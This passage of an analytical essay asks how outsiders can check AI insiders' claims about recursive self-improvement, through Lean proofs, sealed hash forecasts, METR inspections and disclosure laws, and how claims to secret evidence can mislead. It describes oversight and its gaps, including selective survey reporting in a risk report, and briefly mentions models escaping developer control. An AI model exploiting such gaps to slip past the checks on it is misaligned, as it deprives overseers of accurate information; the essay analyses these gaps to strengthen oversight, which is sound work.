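Managers also have some control over the result. Bradshaw (2010) points out that they can influence reported earnings through their accounting choices, and analysts' forecasts through the guidance they give. A manager who predicts earnings of $2.00 a share and sees them heading for $1.98 may be able to make up the difference through accounting choices. Some of managers' accuracy may therefore come from this control rather than from foresight.

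Share trading offers a different test, because insiders risk their own money. In *Are Insider Trades Informative?* (2001), Josef Lakonishok and Inmoo Lee examined trades by insiders at American companies from 1975 to 1995. Over the following year, shares that insiders had bought heavily returned almost eight percentage points more than shares they had sold heavily. The difference fell to about five points after they adjusted for company size and for how cheap the shares were relative to the companies' assets.

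Insiders' purchases predicted returns, mostly at smaller companies, but their sales had no apparent predictive value, perhaps because people sell shares for many reasons, such as buying a house or spreading their risk. More analysts follow large companies, so insiders there have less of an information advantage. The most prominent AI companies also attract enormous attention, but outsiders can analyze only the facts they can see.

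Lakonishok and Lee also found that insiders' trades, added up across thousands of companies, helped to predict the whole stock market. Each insider may have known something about one firm's orders, and combining that knowledge could have revealed something about the economy that no single manager could see. In AI, only a few companies hold most of the private evidence, and they don't pool it.

### Is self-improvement like a company's own earnings?

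Parts of the self-improvement forecast resemble the questions on which managers have an advantage. An AI company's staff should be good at predicting how much of their own research they will hand to AI over the next year. They know which projects are succeeding, how much computing power AI agents will get and what their managers have decided. An outsider would need a good reason to distrust them on this.

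Other parts of a self-improvement forecast look more like forecasts of the wider economy. Progress could slow because of chip shortages, delays in connecting data centres to the electricity grid, new laws or a loss of investor confidence. AI companies know their own contracts and may know a lot about their suppliers, but they have no obvious advantage in predicting a war or an act of Congress.

Whether faster research leads to still faster research doesn't fit neatly into either group. No company controls how quickly useful discoveries become harder to find, but the experiments that would help measure this take place inside companies.

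It can help to separate these parts. Suppose self-improvement by 2030 requires AI to take over most of a company's research, the gains to compound, and no outside obstacle to stop the process. An insider puts the chances at 90, 70 and 90 per cent, each assuming that the earlier conditions hold. An outsider says 50, 40 and 50. Multiplying gives

insider: 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.9 ≈ 57 per cent

outsider: 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 10 per cent.

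If the outsider adopts the insider's figure for the first condition only, the forecast rises from 10 per cent to 18 per cent. If the outsider also moves halfway towards the insider's figure for the second condition, it rises to about 25 per cent. That is still far below 57 per cent, even though the outsider has deferred a lot to the insider on the questions where access should help.

An important difference from earnings is that nobody has ever watched an AI company go through recursive self-improvement. Insiders therefore have no past cases to show them which early signs matter, and they have had no chance to learn from being wrong. Managers, by contrast, have published thousands of forecasts, which researchers can check against the results their companies report every year. Even the intelligence questions had known outcomes within about a year.

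The intelligence studies may understate the value of access in AI. Analysts predict the decisions of foreign leaders who hide their intentions and may not have made up their minds, whereas AI researchers study their own systems and can repeat an experiment when they doubt the result. The forecasting review also suggests that expertise might matter more in machine learning than in geopolitics, because a forecaster needs technical knowledge to understand how a model's abilities develop.

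AI companies also have more influence over whether their forecasts come true than an intelligence agency usually has over foreign events. OpenAI can work to meet its March 2028 target for an automated researcher, as with its research intern. But a company cannot simply decide that its research gains will compound, just as an airline's managers cannot set the price of oil.

Insiders' influence can also make a sound forecast fail. If governments developed the pacing tools that the July statement called for and used them to prevent a rapid acceleration, insiders who had predicted it would look wrong even if they had read their companies' evidence correctly.

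## How can outsiders check what insiders say they have seen?

Investors can compare a manager's earnings forecast with the company's accounts a few months later. AI companies publish no such accounts of their private research, so outsiders need other ways to check what insiders say. Some checks require almost no trust in the company. Others rely on inspectors the company has let in, or on penalties that deter people from making false statements.

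### Proofs from unreleased models

Outsiders can judge some of an unreleased model's work without using the model. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians outside the company checked the proof, and nine of them, including Alon and Bloom, wrote and verified a shorter version.

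Checking a proof by hand takes experts and time. AI companies can avoid this by writing proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI did so in September 2026 with its Millennium Prize proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether the equations allow a smooth flow to reach infinite speed in a finite time, which no real fluid can do. OpenAI's model proved that they do, at least when a smooth force acts on the fluid.

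OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how it happened. The company had been training a new model since 28 August. On 1 September staff heard a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium Prize problems, and they set groups of AI agents to work on all the open ones. For Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove that flows always stay smooth, and others that they can break down. Nearly 100 agents also worked on an easier problem, the same question for a fluid without viscosity, and solved it in about 50 hours.

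The staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them the easier solution. During the run, they switched the agents to a newer version of the model and used OpenAI's coding tool to share each group's most useful ideas with the others. On 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents had started, a group of about 10,000 agents found the proof. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write it in Lean and check it.

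OpenAI described the result on a press call before it published the proof, according to The Next Web. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* notes that once the Lean code was public, outsiders no longer had to take the company's word for the mathematics. The official problem has four versions, and the two that OpenAI settled both allow a smooth force, but the article questioned whether a result involving an outside force met the terms of the prize. It also treated OpenAI's decision not to claim the $1 million as a sign of doubt.

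Outsiders can check a Lean proof quickly even when it is too long for anyone to read. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had found it by working with Claude, and it ran to 17 million lines of code. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), volunteers confirmed four things within about a day:

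- The statement in Lean is the real Riemann hypothesis. Experts had already vetted it for Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
- The code compiles without errors. Dozens of people tried this and got the same output.
- The code proves that exact statement, and not an easier one with some of the terms redefined. Two independent tools compared them.
- Each step follows logically from the axioms. Several separately written checkers accepted the proof, and two of these come with their own formal proof that they cannot accept a false one.

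Maier (2026) observes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that nobody, including Alpöge, can yet explain the whole argument. Outsiders can be sure that the theorem is true without understanding the proof or trusting the people who produced it.

### What a proof leaves out

A Lean file doesn't record how much computation went into finding the proof or how many attempts failed. OpenAI volunteered that its agents wrote about 130 billion tokens while solving Navier–Stokes, and about 300 billion across all the problems they tried. More than half of the tokens therefore went to other problems, and the only other solution the company reported from this effort was the one for a fluid without viscosity. Nobody could have worked this out from the code if OpenAI hadn't disclosed it.

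Companies do sometimes disclose failures. In August Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) described how an unreleased research version of Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but made progress on a related problem along the way. But the company had a success to report alongside that failure, and it has less reason to announce an attempt that produced nothing.

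The code also doesn't show how much people helped. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites a Quanta Magazine report that contrasts the 377 mathematical results OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt, with Alpöge's work, in which he guided Claude through months of repeated attempts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account that he started from ideas that worked in a simplified case and guided the work to the right analogous situation, and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. His account may well be accurate, but the 17 million lines of code can't confirm it, because they would look the same if Claude had needed correcting every hour.

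Even the written explanation of a proof can be misleading. OpenAI published an ordinary mathematical paper along with its Lean proof for Navier–Stokes, and *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that the two contain different arguments. The Lean proof still establishes the theorem, but an outsider who studied the paper to learn how the model reasons would be studying an argument the computer had not checked.

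Lean also cannot show where the ideas came from. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working with Alpöge on the problem without viscosity. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, he alleged that OpenAI had learned of their progress and adopted their method. OpenAI denied this, although its solution to the full problem followed a similar method. It later said it could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. If people supplied the decisive idea, the proof is weaker evidence of what the model can do. The newsletter *The AI Architect* raises the same concern about ten other OpenAI proofs, which might repeat arguments that someone had already written down.

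Outsiders also depend on the company to tell them which model produced a proof. Quanta Magazine reported that the Navier–Stokes model was not available to the public, but nothing in the code confirms this. If a released model failed on the same problem, that would be some evidence that an unreleased one had solved it. Henry Yuen, who had proved a weaker version of a theorem in quantum computing in 2016, gave the stronger version to the public model GPT-5.5 about a month before OpenAI proved it. He writes in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that GPT-5.5 made little progress. But one expert has far fewer resources than a company, so the difference may be partly due to computing power. A fairer test would give both models the same budget and the same help.

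Proofs are therefore good evidence that insiders have seen something outsiders have not, which is the first premise of the case for deference. They are much weaker evidence for the next premise, that what insiders have seen bears on self-improvement. However, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, argues in a post quoted by Mowshowitz that the methods behind the Riemann proof should generalise to anything that can definitely be tested, including "make AI better at making AI".

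The argument has some force, since Claude is already superhuman at speeding up training code, where a computer can also score the result. But a proof search can tolerate many failures because checking each attempt takes little compute. If one idea in 10,000 works, a system that tests 10,000 ideas has a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one, while a system that tests 20 has a 0.2 per cent chance. A company can run thousands of small experiments, but it can't try thousands of training methods at full scale. Whether mathematical success carries over to AI research depends on how well small experiments predict large ones, and a proof provides no evidence about that.

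### Waiting for the release

When a company releases a model, outsiders can compare it with what insiders said about it beforehand. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3, then unreleased, had scored about 25 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics. No earlier model had scored more than about 2 per cent. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch AI, which had created the test, measured a score of about 10 per cent.

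Chance can't explain a gap that large. Epoch used 290 problems and thought OpenAI had probably used an earlier set of 180. The standard error of the difference between the two scores is then

√(0.25 × 0.75/180 + 0.10 × 0.90/290) ≈ 3.7 percentage points,

so the 15-point gap is about four standard errors. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have let the model use more computation, given it better tools or tested it on different problems. ARC Prize, an organisation that had tested the December version on its own benchmark, said that the released o3 was a different model.

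OpenAI had not invented the 25 per cent score that made headlines, but it came from a system that the public never received. OpenAI's December results also included a lower figure close to Epoch's. OpenAI had paid for the creation of FrontierMath and had access to most of the problems, though it had agreed not to train on them. Epoch disclosed the funding and access only when OpenAI announced o3.

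The higher score was, however, a useful guide to the following year. The AI Digest's forecasters, who had seen OpenAI's figures, predicted the best FrontierMath result of 2025 almost exactly. An outsider who dismissed the announcement after Epoch's test would have forecast less accurately than one who believed it.

Anthropic did not release Claude Mythos Preview to the general public, but outsiders can check part of what the company said about it without access to the model. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic said the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in software, including virtually every major operating system and browser, and had written working attacks without human guidance. Once programmers have fixed a flaw, they can publish it, and anyone can see that it was real. One flaw in the operating system OpenBSD had gone unnoticed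 for 27 years.

Only outside testers with Anthropic's permission to use the model could check the rest. Britain's AISI tested Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's computer network. The model completed all 32 steps in three of its ten attempts, which no previous model had done even once. AISI warned that the simulation had no human defenders, so it could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-protected network. METR's 3.1-hour result measured a broader ability, completing long software tasks.

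These tests support Anthropic's claims about the model's ability to attack computers and make it harder to dismiss the warnings as hype. A government's reaction is weaker support. In June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5, the safeguarded successor to Mythos Preview, days after its release. The officials clearly believed the model could be dangerous, but their belief may have rested partly on what Anthropic told them.

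Testing a model after its announcement mostly checks whether insiders described it accurately, but it can't show whether they are right about later models. Outsiders also need to confirm they are testing the version insiders described, and they can't test a model if the company uses it only for its own research and gives no one else access.

### Sealed forecasts

An insider who can't publish private evidence could still publish a sealed forecast for outsiders to score later. The insider would publish a cryptographic hash, which is a short code that a program computes from the forecast's text. The widely used SHA-256 method turns a text of any length into a 64-character code. Anyone with the text can compute the code quickly, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from the code or to find two texts with the same code.

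The procedure has four steps:

1. The insider writes a forecast with a probability, a deadline and a clear rule for deciding the result. An example would be a 70 per cent chance that, by the end of 2027, an AI system at the company will have run a research project from idea to finished result without human help.
2. The insider adds a long string of random characters to the text.
3. The insider computes the hash and publishes it somewhere that records the date.
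4. After the deadline, the insider publishes the text and the random string. Anyone can compute the hash again and confirm that not a single comma has changed.

The random string stops people from guessing the forecast. Without it, a reader who suspected the text was just "yes" or "no" could hash each word and see which one matched.

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, more than 99 per cent of the flaws the model had found were still unfixed, and describing them would have helped attackers. The company therefore published hashes of some of its reports and promised to reveal the reports once the flaws had been fixed. Outsiders can then confirm that Anthropic already had those reports in April.

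A hash proves that someone wrote a text, but not how many other texts they wrote. Suppose an insider with no special insight seals 20 forecasts of surprising events, each with a 20 per cent chance of happening, and later opens only the successful ones. The chance of having at least one success to show is

1 − 0.8^20 ≈ 99 per cent.

An insider could seal 1,024 notes, one for each possible set of answers to ten yes-or-no questions, and later open only the correct one and delete the rest. The insider would then appear to have predicted all ten answers.

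To avoid revealing only the forecasts that came true, insiders could put all their forecasts in one numbered list, seal it with a single hash, and announce the opening date in advance. They would then have to reveal all of the list or none of it. If they never opened it, outsiders should assume that the forecasts did badly. Insiders would also have to register under their real names, at least with a trusted organiser, since someone with two anonymous accounts could seal opposite predictions and reveal only the correct one. Outsiders would need to answer the same questions on the same day, because an insider's good score means little if outsiders would have scored just as well.

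A sealed forecast can also come true because the event has already happened. Alpöge and Claude completed their proof on 16 November. About that time, according to Mowshowitz, forecasters on the website Metaculus still expected the Riemann hypothesis to remain unresolved until 2035. If a colleague who knew about the proof had sealed a prediction that day, it would have looked impressive four days later. It would have been excellent evidence that the colleague had access, but it wouldn't have shown whether they had good judgement. A test of how well insiders interpret their evidence has to use questions about events that nobody inside the company knows about yet.

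Outsiders could learn from sealed forecasts by the end of 2027 which insiders had been right about automated research, but an official who has to make a decision this winter can't read them yet.

### Letting an inspector in

Much of the evidence about self-improvement consists of logs, surveys and experiments that a company won't publish, but an outside inspector can examine some of it in confidence. METR did this for the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. In that section Anthropic argued that self-improvement was not yet a danger, rather than making a forecast. The company claimed a very low risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field.

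According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic shared with METR an internal review of the report, some results from its monitoring for signs of faster AI research, and the questions from a staff survey. METR could also draw on an earlier review, in which it saw passages that Anthropic had removed from another public report and received answers to more than two dozen questions.

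The survey mattered most, because Opus 4.6 had already reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work. Sixteen employees said whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest answer they could choose was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent. If all 16 had put the chance at 40 per cent, they would all have chosen "unlikely" and Anthropic could still have reported that nobody thought the model had reached the threshold, so such a report falls far short of showing that the risk is very low.

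Five of the 16 participants did not choose "unlikely" at first. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It did not question the people whose answers had been reassuring. It then reported that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. But METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no", which an ordinary reader of the report could not have discovered.

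METR also objected that a model could greatly accelerate AI research without fully automating it, for example if people still chose the research goals while AI did everything else. Anthropic's case against full automation did not rule this out.

METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about the risk, based on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. With only Anthropic's report to go on, METR would probably have disagreed. It thought Anthropic was right but had not shown it, and it needed a released model to reach that judgement.

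METR could not verify everything. It saw only summaries of Anthropic's conversations with the five employees, though it had no reason to think that anyone had strongly pressured them. It found the report's summaries of the survey and the monitoring generally consistent with what Anthropic had told it privately. That makes careless or selective reporting less likely, but Anthropic supplied both versions. METR also did not assess whether Anthropic was justified in leaving the private evidence out of the public report.

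Inspection also took time. METR began the official review on 6 March and published it on 8 May. By then, Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover, for more than ten weeks. In August Anthropic again rated the risk from automated research as low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary, describes the company as noticeably less confident this time because models had outgrown its best tests. According to Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, could request an outside review of the August report but had not done so.

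### Who controls what the inspector publishes?

Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review of the February report and to remove sensitive passages, but it did neither. It also let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if the review had never appeared.

METR had more independence in a larger exercise from February to March 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, the models' raw reasoning, and private information about the pace of progress. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that the companies had no right to approve the final publication, but they did decide which of their private information METR could disclose.

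The companies could also withdraw without any announcement at any point before they had approved that information. If a fifth company had joined and then left because it disliked what METR was finding, the public would not know. METR mentioned removed information only when it considered that information highly relevant to its conclusions. It also admits that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and that its need for good relations with the companies influenced these decisions. AI companies have also given METR access to models and free use of them for its research.

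METR's candour about the terms is a reason to trust it more than an inspector who hides such terms. Outsiders can put considerable weight on the claims METR made, since it stands by them and had few reasons to exaggerate. But the terms limit what outsiders can infer, so the absence of criticism should carry much less weight.

An inspector can check whether a company's public account matches its evidence and whether staff have drawn reasonable conclusions from that evidence. Later in the year, METR went further at Anthropic and used unpublished data to estimate how fast the company was improving its models. But an inspector sees only what the company has chosen to record and share. If nobody has run the experiments that would show whether research gains compound, an inspector can report only that the evidence is missing.

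### Reports that the law requires

Outsiders don't have to rely on a company's goodwill when the law requires disclosure. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires regular reports on catastrophic risks from models used internally. It also bans materially false or misleading statements about such risks, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, and protects certain employees who report serious dangers to the authorities.

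SB 53 has two large gaps for forecasters of self-improvement. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes help with biological weapons and models that escape their developer's control, but not faster AI research in itself, so a company could comply without reporting its research speedup. The reports are also exempt from public-records requests, so officials may learn something important that academics and journalists don't.

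Unlike METR, the European Commission can require AI companies to cooperate with its checks. Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has allowed it to demand documents from companies that provide general-purpose models in the EU, and to evaluate the models itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for supplying misleading information.

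However, the Act largely exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. A company could argue that the exemption covers a model that only its own researchers use, which is the kind of model most relevant to self-improvement. The Commission could still learn from documents about models already on sale, for example how much earlier models helped build them.

### What investors can sue over

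Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public added legal pressure to be accurate. Under American securities law, people who buy shares in such an offering can sue if the registration document contained an untrue statement of an important fact, or was misleading because it left one out. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can also be liable unless they made a reasonable investigation, so lawyers check these documents line by line.

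This makes the filing a better source than an interview for facts about the company at that time. Anthropic warned in it that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. If Anthropic had already passed the threshold and knew it, investors could argue that "may" was misleading. But the warning would not be false if Anthropic never passed the threshold, because it described only a possibility.

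A company can also be sued over an opinion. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a registration document can mislead investors if the company leaves out important facts about its basis. If a company wrote that it believed its research gains would compound, but omitted that its only relevant experiment had suggested the opposite, investors might have a case even if every executive believed the statement.

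Liability encourages caution more than accuracy. Shareholders who sue after a share price falls typically complain that the company hid a danger, so companies list every risk their lawyers can think of, including many that never materialise. A statement that would embarrass the company if false, such as a figure for how much of its research is done by AI, deserves more weight than a warning in a long list.

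### Testimony and anonymous interviews

Field, who led the 25 interviews with AI researchers, wants Congress to question chief executives and senior researchers under oath about self-improvement. Everyone interviewed agreed that the government and the public should know more about AI developments that companies might keep internal.

An oath works best for questions about the past, because a witness commits perjury by knowingly saying something false, not by making a bad forecast. Asking "Will AI soon improve itself?" would therefore reveal little beyond what executives already say in interviews. Members of Congress would learn more by asking when staff first used a particular model, whether it had ever completed a research project without help, and what the company's experiments had shown about the returns to more AI labour. Witnesses could answer the most sensitive questions in a closed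 session, though the public would then have to rely on what the members said afterwards.

Field also suggests that CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, should regularly interview researchers at the top companies and keep their names secret. This would give officials views that no press office had approved. If the same researchers answered the same questions every few months, officials could see whether access to new unreleased models changed the researchers' forecasts.

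Insiders who speak anonymously have less reason to fear angering their employer, but they also don't risk being wrong in public. The interviewers would need to confirm privately what each person had been able to see, because a researcher who is afraid to speak openly may still be repeating office gossip. They could ask for details that a second employee could confirm independently. Even then, the interviews would be better evidence of what insiders believe than of whether their beliefs are justified.

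### When silence is informative

Insiders could often offer more proof than they do. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed why outsiders can learn from proof being withheld. Their argument applies when someone has private information, can easily prove it, and can't get away with lying about it, but is free to say nothing.

Suppose five companies have measured how much AI speeds up their research. Their results are 1.2, 1.4, 1.6, 1.8 and 2.0 times, and each company wants investors to believe that its figure is high. Investors know the five figures but not which company has which. If every company stays silent, investors will assume the average, 1.6, for each. The company with 2.0 can do better by publishing its proof. That lowers the average of the remaining four to 1.5, so the companies with 1.8 and 1.6 have reason to publish too. The last two average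 1.3, so the company with 1.4 also publishes. Only the company with 1.2 has nothing to gain from publishing, and investors can work out its figure from its silence.

On this reasoning, an insider should lose credibility for claiming to have decisive evidence but choosing not to prove it when doing so would be easy. That standard is fair for mathematical results. Publishing a finished proof usually reveals little about how to build the model that produced it, so a company that announced a major theorem but refused for months to show anyone the proof would deserve suspicion.

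Proving a research speedup is riskier, because rivals might learn which methods work from the same logs that would convince a sceptic. Suppose disclosure hurts each company as much as a drop of 0.35 in its perceived speedup. The company with a speedup of 2.0 still publishes, because it ends up with the equivalent of 1.65, which is better than being taken for average. The company with 1.8 would end up with 1.45 if it published and 1.5, the average of the four that remain, if it didn't, so it keeps quiet. The other three do the same, and investors can no longer tell the company with 1.8 from the one with 1.2.

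Safety concerns can have the same effect. Anthropic had a good reason not to describe thousands of unfixed software flaws, and a company that discovered an easy route to self-improvement might have a good reason not to publish it. If a company publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell from that alone whether it got a weak result, got a dangerous one, or never ran the experiment.

The argument also depends on outsiders knowing what the company wants them to believe. An AI company may want investors to think that its research is accelerating and regulators to think that everything is under control. A high figure would please investors but alarm regulators, so a company might prefer to be vague whichever of the five results it had. An individual employee's silence is even less informative, because a confidentiality agreement may forbid them to speak whatever they have seen.

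Confidential inspection can restore some of the argument's force by letting companies prove their claims while revealing less. A company that won't show its logs to rivals could show them to an inspector who publishes only the estimated speedup and its margin of error. Trade secrets would explain a refusal of that offer less well than a refusal to publish the logs. But outsiders can draw the inference only if they know who refused, and METR's pilot allowed companies to withdraw without a public announcement.

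## How can a claim to private knowledge be misused?

An insider can argue, "If you knew what we know, you would agree," even if the insider or their employer refuses to let outsiders inspect the evidence. An outsider can't refute this. If the outsider points to slow progress on public tests, the insider can answer that the private results are better. The insider can say this whether the private results are decisive, weak or imaginary, so it should persuade nobody by itself.

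Two people with similar access can also cite that access to support opposite conclusions. Jeremy Hadfield and Jacob Coxon both worked at Anthropic in the summer of 2026. Hadfield thought the current pace was not yet dangerous, while Coxon resigned in protest. Either could have told an outsider to trust someone who had seen the evidence.

### Cheap talk

Economists use the term cheap talk for statements that the speaker can make freely and the listener can't check. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a well-informed sender and a receiver whose decision affects them both. It shows that the sender reveals only a range containing the truth, and that under certain assumptions the receiver learns more when the two want similar things.

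Suppose a company knows what share of its research could be done by AI without human help, and outsiders think every figure from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely. Outsiders want to know the true figure, but the company is raising money and wants them to believe one that is 10 points too high. The company would add 10 points if outsiders took its number at face value, and 20 if they learned to subtract 10.

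The company can still send a cruder message by saying "low" if the figure is below 30 and "high" if it is above. Outsiders who hear "low" will guess 15, the middle of that range, and those who hear "high" will guess 65. A company whose true figure is 30 wants outsiders to believe 40, which is 25 points from either guess, so it has no reason to prefer one message. At any other figure, the accurate message serves the company better, so it tells the truth. But an outsider who hears "high" learns only that the figure is between 30 and 100.

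Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, of a course at MIT, derives the general rule for this kind of example. Each range has to be wider than the one below it by four times the exaggeration that the sender wants. If b is that exaggeration as a fraction of the whole scale, the company can distinguish N ranges only if

2 × N × (N − 1) × b < 1.

A company that wants to exaggerate by 2 points can credibly distinguish five levels, and one that wants to exaggerate by 5 points can distinguish three. At 25 points or more, outsiders learn nothing from its statements.

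The low range in the example is narrower than the high one, so when a speaker has a motive to exaggerate, outsiders learn more from a modest statement than from a bold one. In April, when Anthropic judged that AI's contribution was "well short of" doubling its pace of progress, investors had more reason to believe it than if it had announced a doubling. A regulator who suspected the company of playing down its progress would have had more reason to believe the announcement of a doubling.

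Someone whose boasts aren't credible can still make credible comparisons. Wolitzky describes a seller with two goods who gains equally from selling either, and can therefore honestly tell a buyer which is better. This advice raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds. An AI company that wants attention for any achievement might likewise be honest about whether its new model is better at finding software flaws or at designing experiments. If investors cared more about one of these skills, however, the company would have reason to name that one every time, and its comparison would no longer be credible.

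An AI company can be sued or fined for a false statement, so most of what AI companies say is not quite cheap talk. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats cheap talk as one end of a continuum. The other end is the situation that Grossman and Milgrom studied, in which a company can withhold its evidence but cannot lie about it. Even then, the company can mislead outsiders who don't know how much evidence it is withholding.

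### The best three of twenty measures

Suppose a company tracks 20 measures of its research speed, such as the number of experiments each researcher completes. Nothing has changed since last quarter except for random noise, which makes each measure's quarterly change follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 10 per cent, independently of the others. On average, the best three will show rises of about 19, 14 and 11 per cent. If the company publishes only those, research will appear to outsiders to have sped up by about 15 per cent in one quarter. The average change across all 20 measures will typically be only about 2 points from zero.

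An outsider who thought the company tracked only three measures would be impressed, because three measures chosen in advance would average 15 per cent or more by luck only about once in 200 quarters. They would learn almost nothing from the result if they knew that these were the best three of 20, since they would then expect one like it every quarter. The distortion would be smaller with real measures, which tend to rise and fall together.

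In the same quarter, the worst three measures would show a slowdown of about 15 per cent. The company could therefore tell investors that its research was speeding up and regulators that it was slowing down, without giving either a false figure. To show that it wasn't doing this, the company could name its measures before it had the results and then report all of them every quarter.

### Is "too dangerous to release" an advertisement?

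OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early language model, in *Better language models and their implications* (February 2019). The announcement included some very fluent passages and disclosed in a footnote that staff had chosen them by hand. It took a few tries to get a good passage, and even on familiar topics such as Brexit, the model wrote something reasonable only about half the time.

When OpenAI announced GPT-2, it released only a much smaller version, so outsiders could not run the full model to judge for themselves. OpenAI feared that people would use the full model to write fake news, impersonate others and automate spam. It called the decision an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right. It acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped to gain time for a discussion. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who now help to lead Anthropic, wrote the announcement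 with five others.

According to VentureBeat, critics including François Chollet, who founded the Keras software library, called OpenAI's decision to withhold the full model a publicity stunt. The digital-rights group EFF objected that OpenAI had let a few journalists use the model before the announcement, and that headlines such as "Brace for the robot apocalypse" followed. Academics had no access, so they couldn't say how frightening the model really was. EFF added that OpenAI had published a list of dangers but no rigorous assessment of them.

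EFF also rejected OpenAI's comparison with "responsible disclosure" in computer security, in which researchers keep a flaw secret until someone has fixed it. No software company could fix the public's readiness to believe fake text, and OpenAI had set no date for releasing the model.

OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in stages and the full model after nine months. By then it had "seen no strong evidence of misuse so far", though it acknowledged that it could not know about every threat. Outside researchers working with OpenAI had found that extremist groups could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. In a survey, people rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next size down, and this small difference made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. A company that wanted only publicity would have had little reason to do this work. But EFF's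 criticism is still strong, because for months outsiders could not test claims that had already frightened newspaper readers.

According to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*, no major developer withheld another model as too dangerous for the public until Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic wanted to give defenders time to prepare. It said that general release would need very strong safeguards against misuse, which it had not yet built, and that it knew of no other developer that had.

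Peter Swire, a cybersecurity professor at Georgia Tech, told Scientific American that the announcement was "a PR success, if nothing else", and that many of his colleagues saw the model as more of the same. Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, thought it was a big deal but not the end of the world, and said that organisations rarely lose money by predicting calamity. Both men accepted that Mythos Preview was a significant advance. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* compared Anthropic's decision to restrict the model with OpenAI's decision in 2019, and concluded that Anthropic's caution might be justified but had "elements of a publicity stunt". Willison found the security risks credible and the restriction a reasonable trade-off.

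Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Anthropic was selling a public version less than three months after the April announcement, at twice the price of its Opus models. A sceptic could see that announcement as the start of a long sales campaign, but Anthropic had said at the time that it eventually wanted customers to have models of this class, once it had suitable safeguards. The public version automatically passes risky requests to a weaker model, so the June release was consistent with that plan.

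A claim that serves as advertising can still be true. Fortune (2026) wrote that fear of Mythos might be justified and that fear is also effective marketing. A cautious company and one seeking publicity might both announce that a model is too dangerous to release, so the announcement is weak evidence of which kind of company made it. Anthropic's decision to let Britain's AISI test the model is stronger evidence, because a company that was bluffing would have avoided such a test. AISI's results supported the central claim about the model's hacking ability.

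### Private briefings

A company can tailor private claims to each audience, whereas investors, officials and rivals could all read what Anthropic said about Mythos Preview. Suppose the company in the cheap-talk example wants investors to believe a figure 10 points too high and regulators to believe one 10 points too low. If it cares equally about both and has to give everyone the same figure, the two motives cancel out and it does best by telling the truth. If it can brief the two groups separately, it has reason to exaggerate its progress to investors and play it down to regulators.

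Anonymous briefings also make it hard to hold anyone accountable for a failed forecast. A reporter can confirm that a source works at a company but usually can't see the results the source describes. Readers may count one opinion several times if the same person talks to several reporters, or if several people repeat the same office rumour. Mills's November report on unreleased models drew on a large number of sources, which reduces this danger but doesn't remove it.

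A company can appeal to secret knowledge when lobbying for or against a bill. It can tell lawmakers that its next model makes a new rule urgent, or that the people who drafted the rule don't understand how the latest models work. Lawmakers who hear this in a private meeting should ask whether the company will repeat it in public or show the evidence to an auditor. If the company will do neither, they have little reason to change their votes.

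### Betting on company secrets

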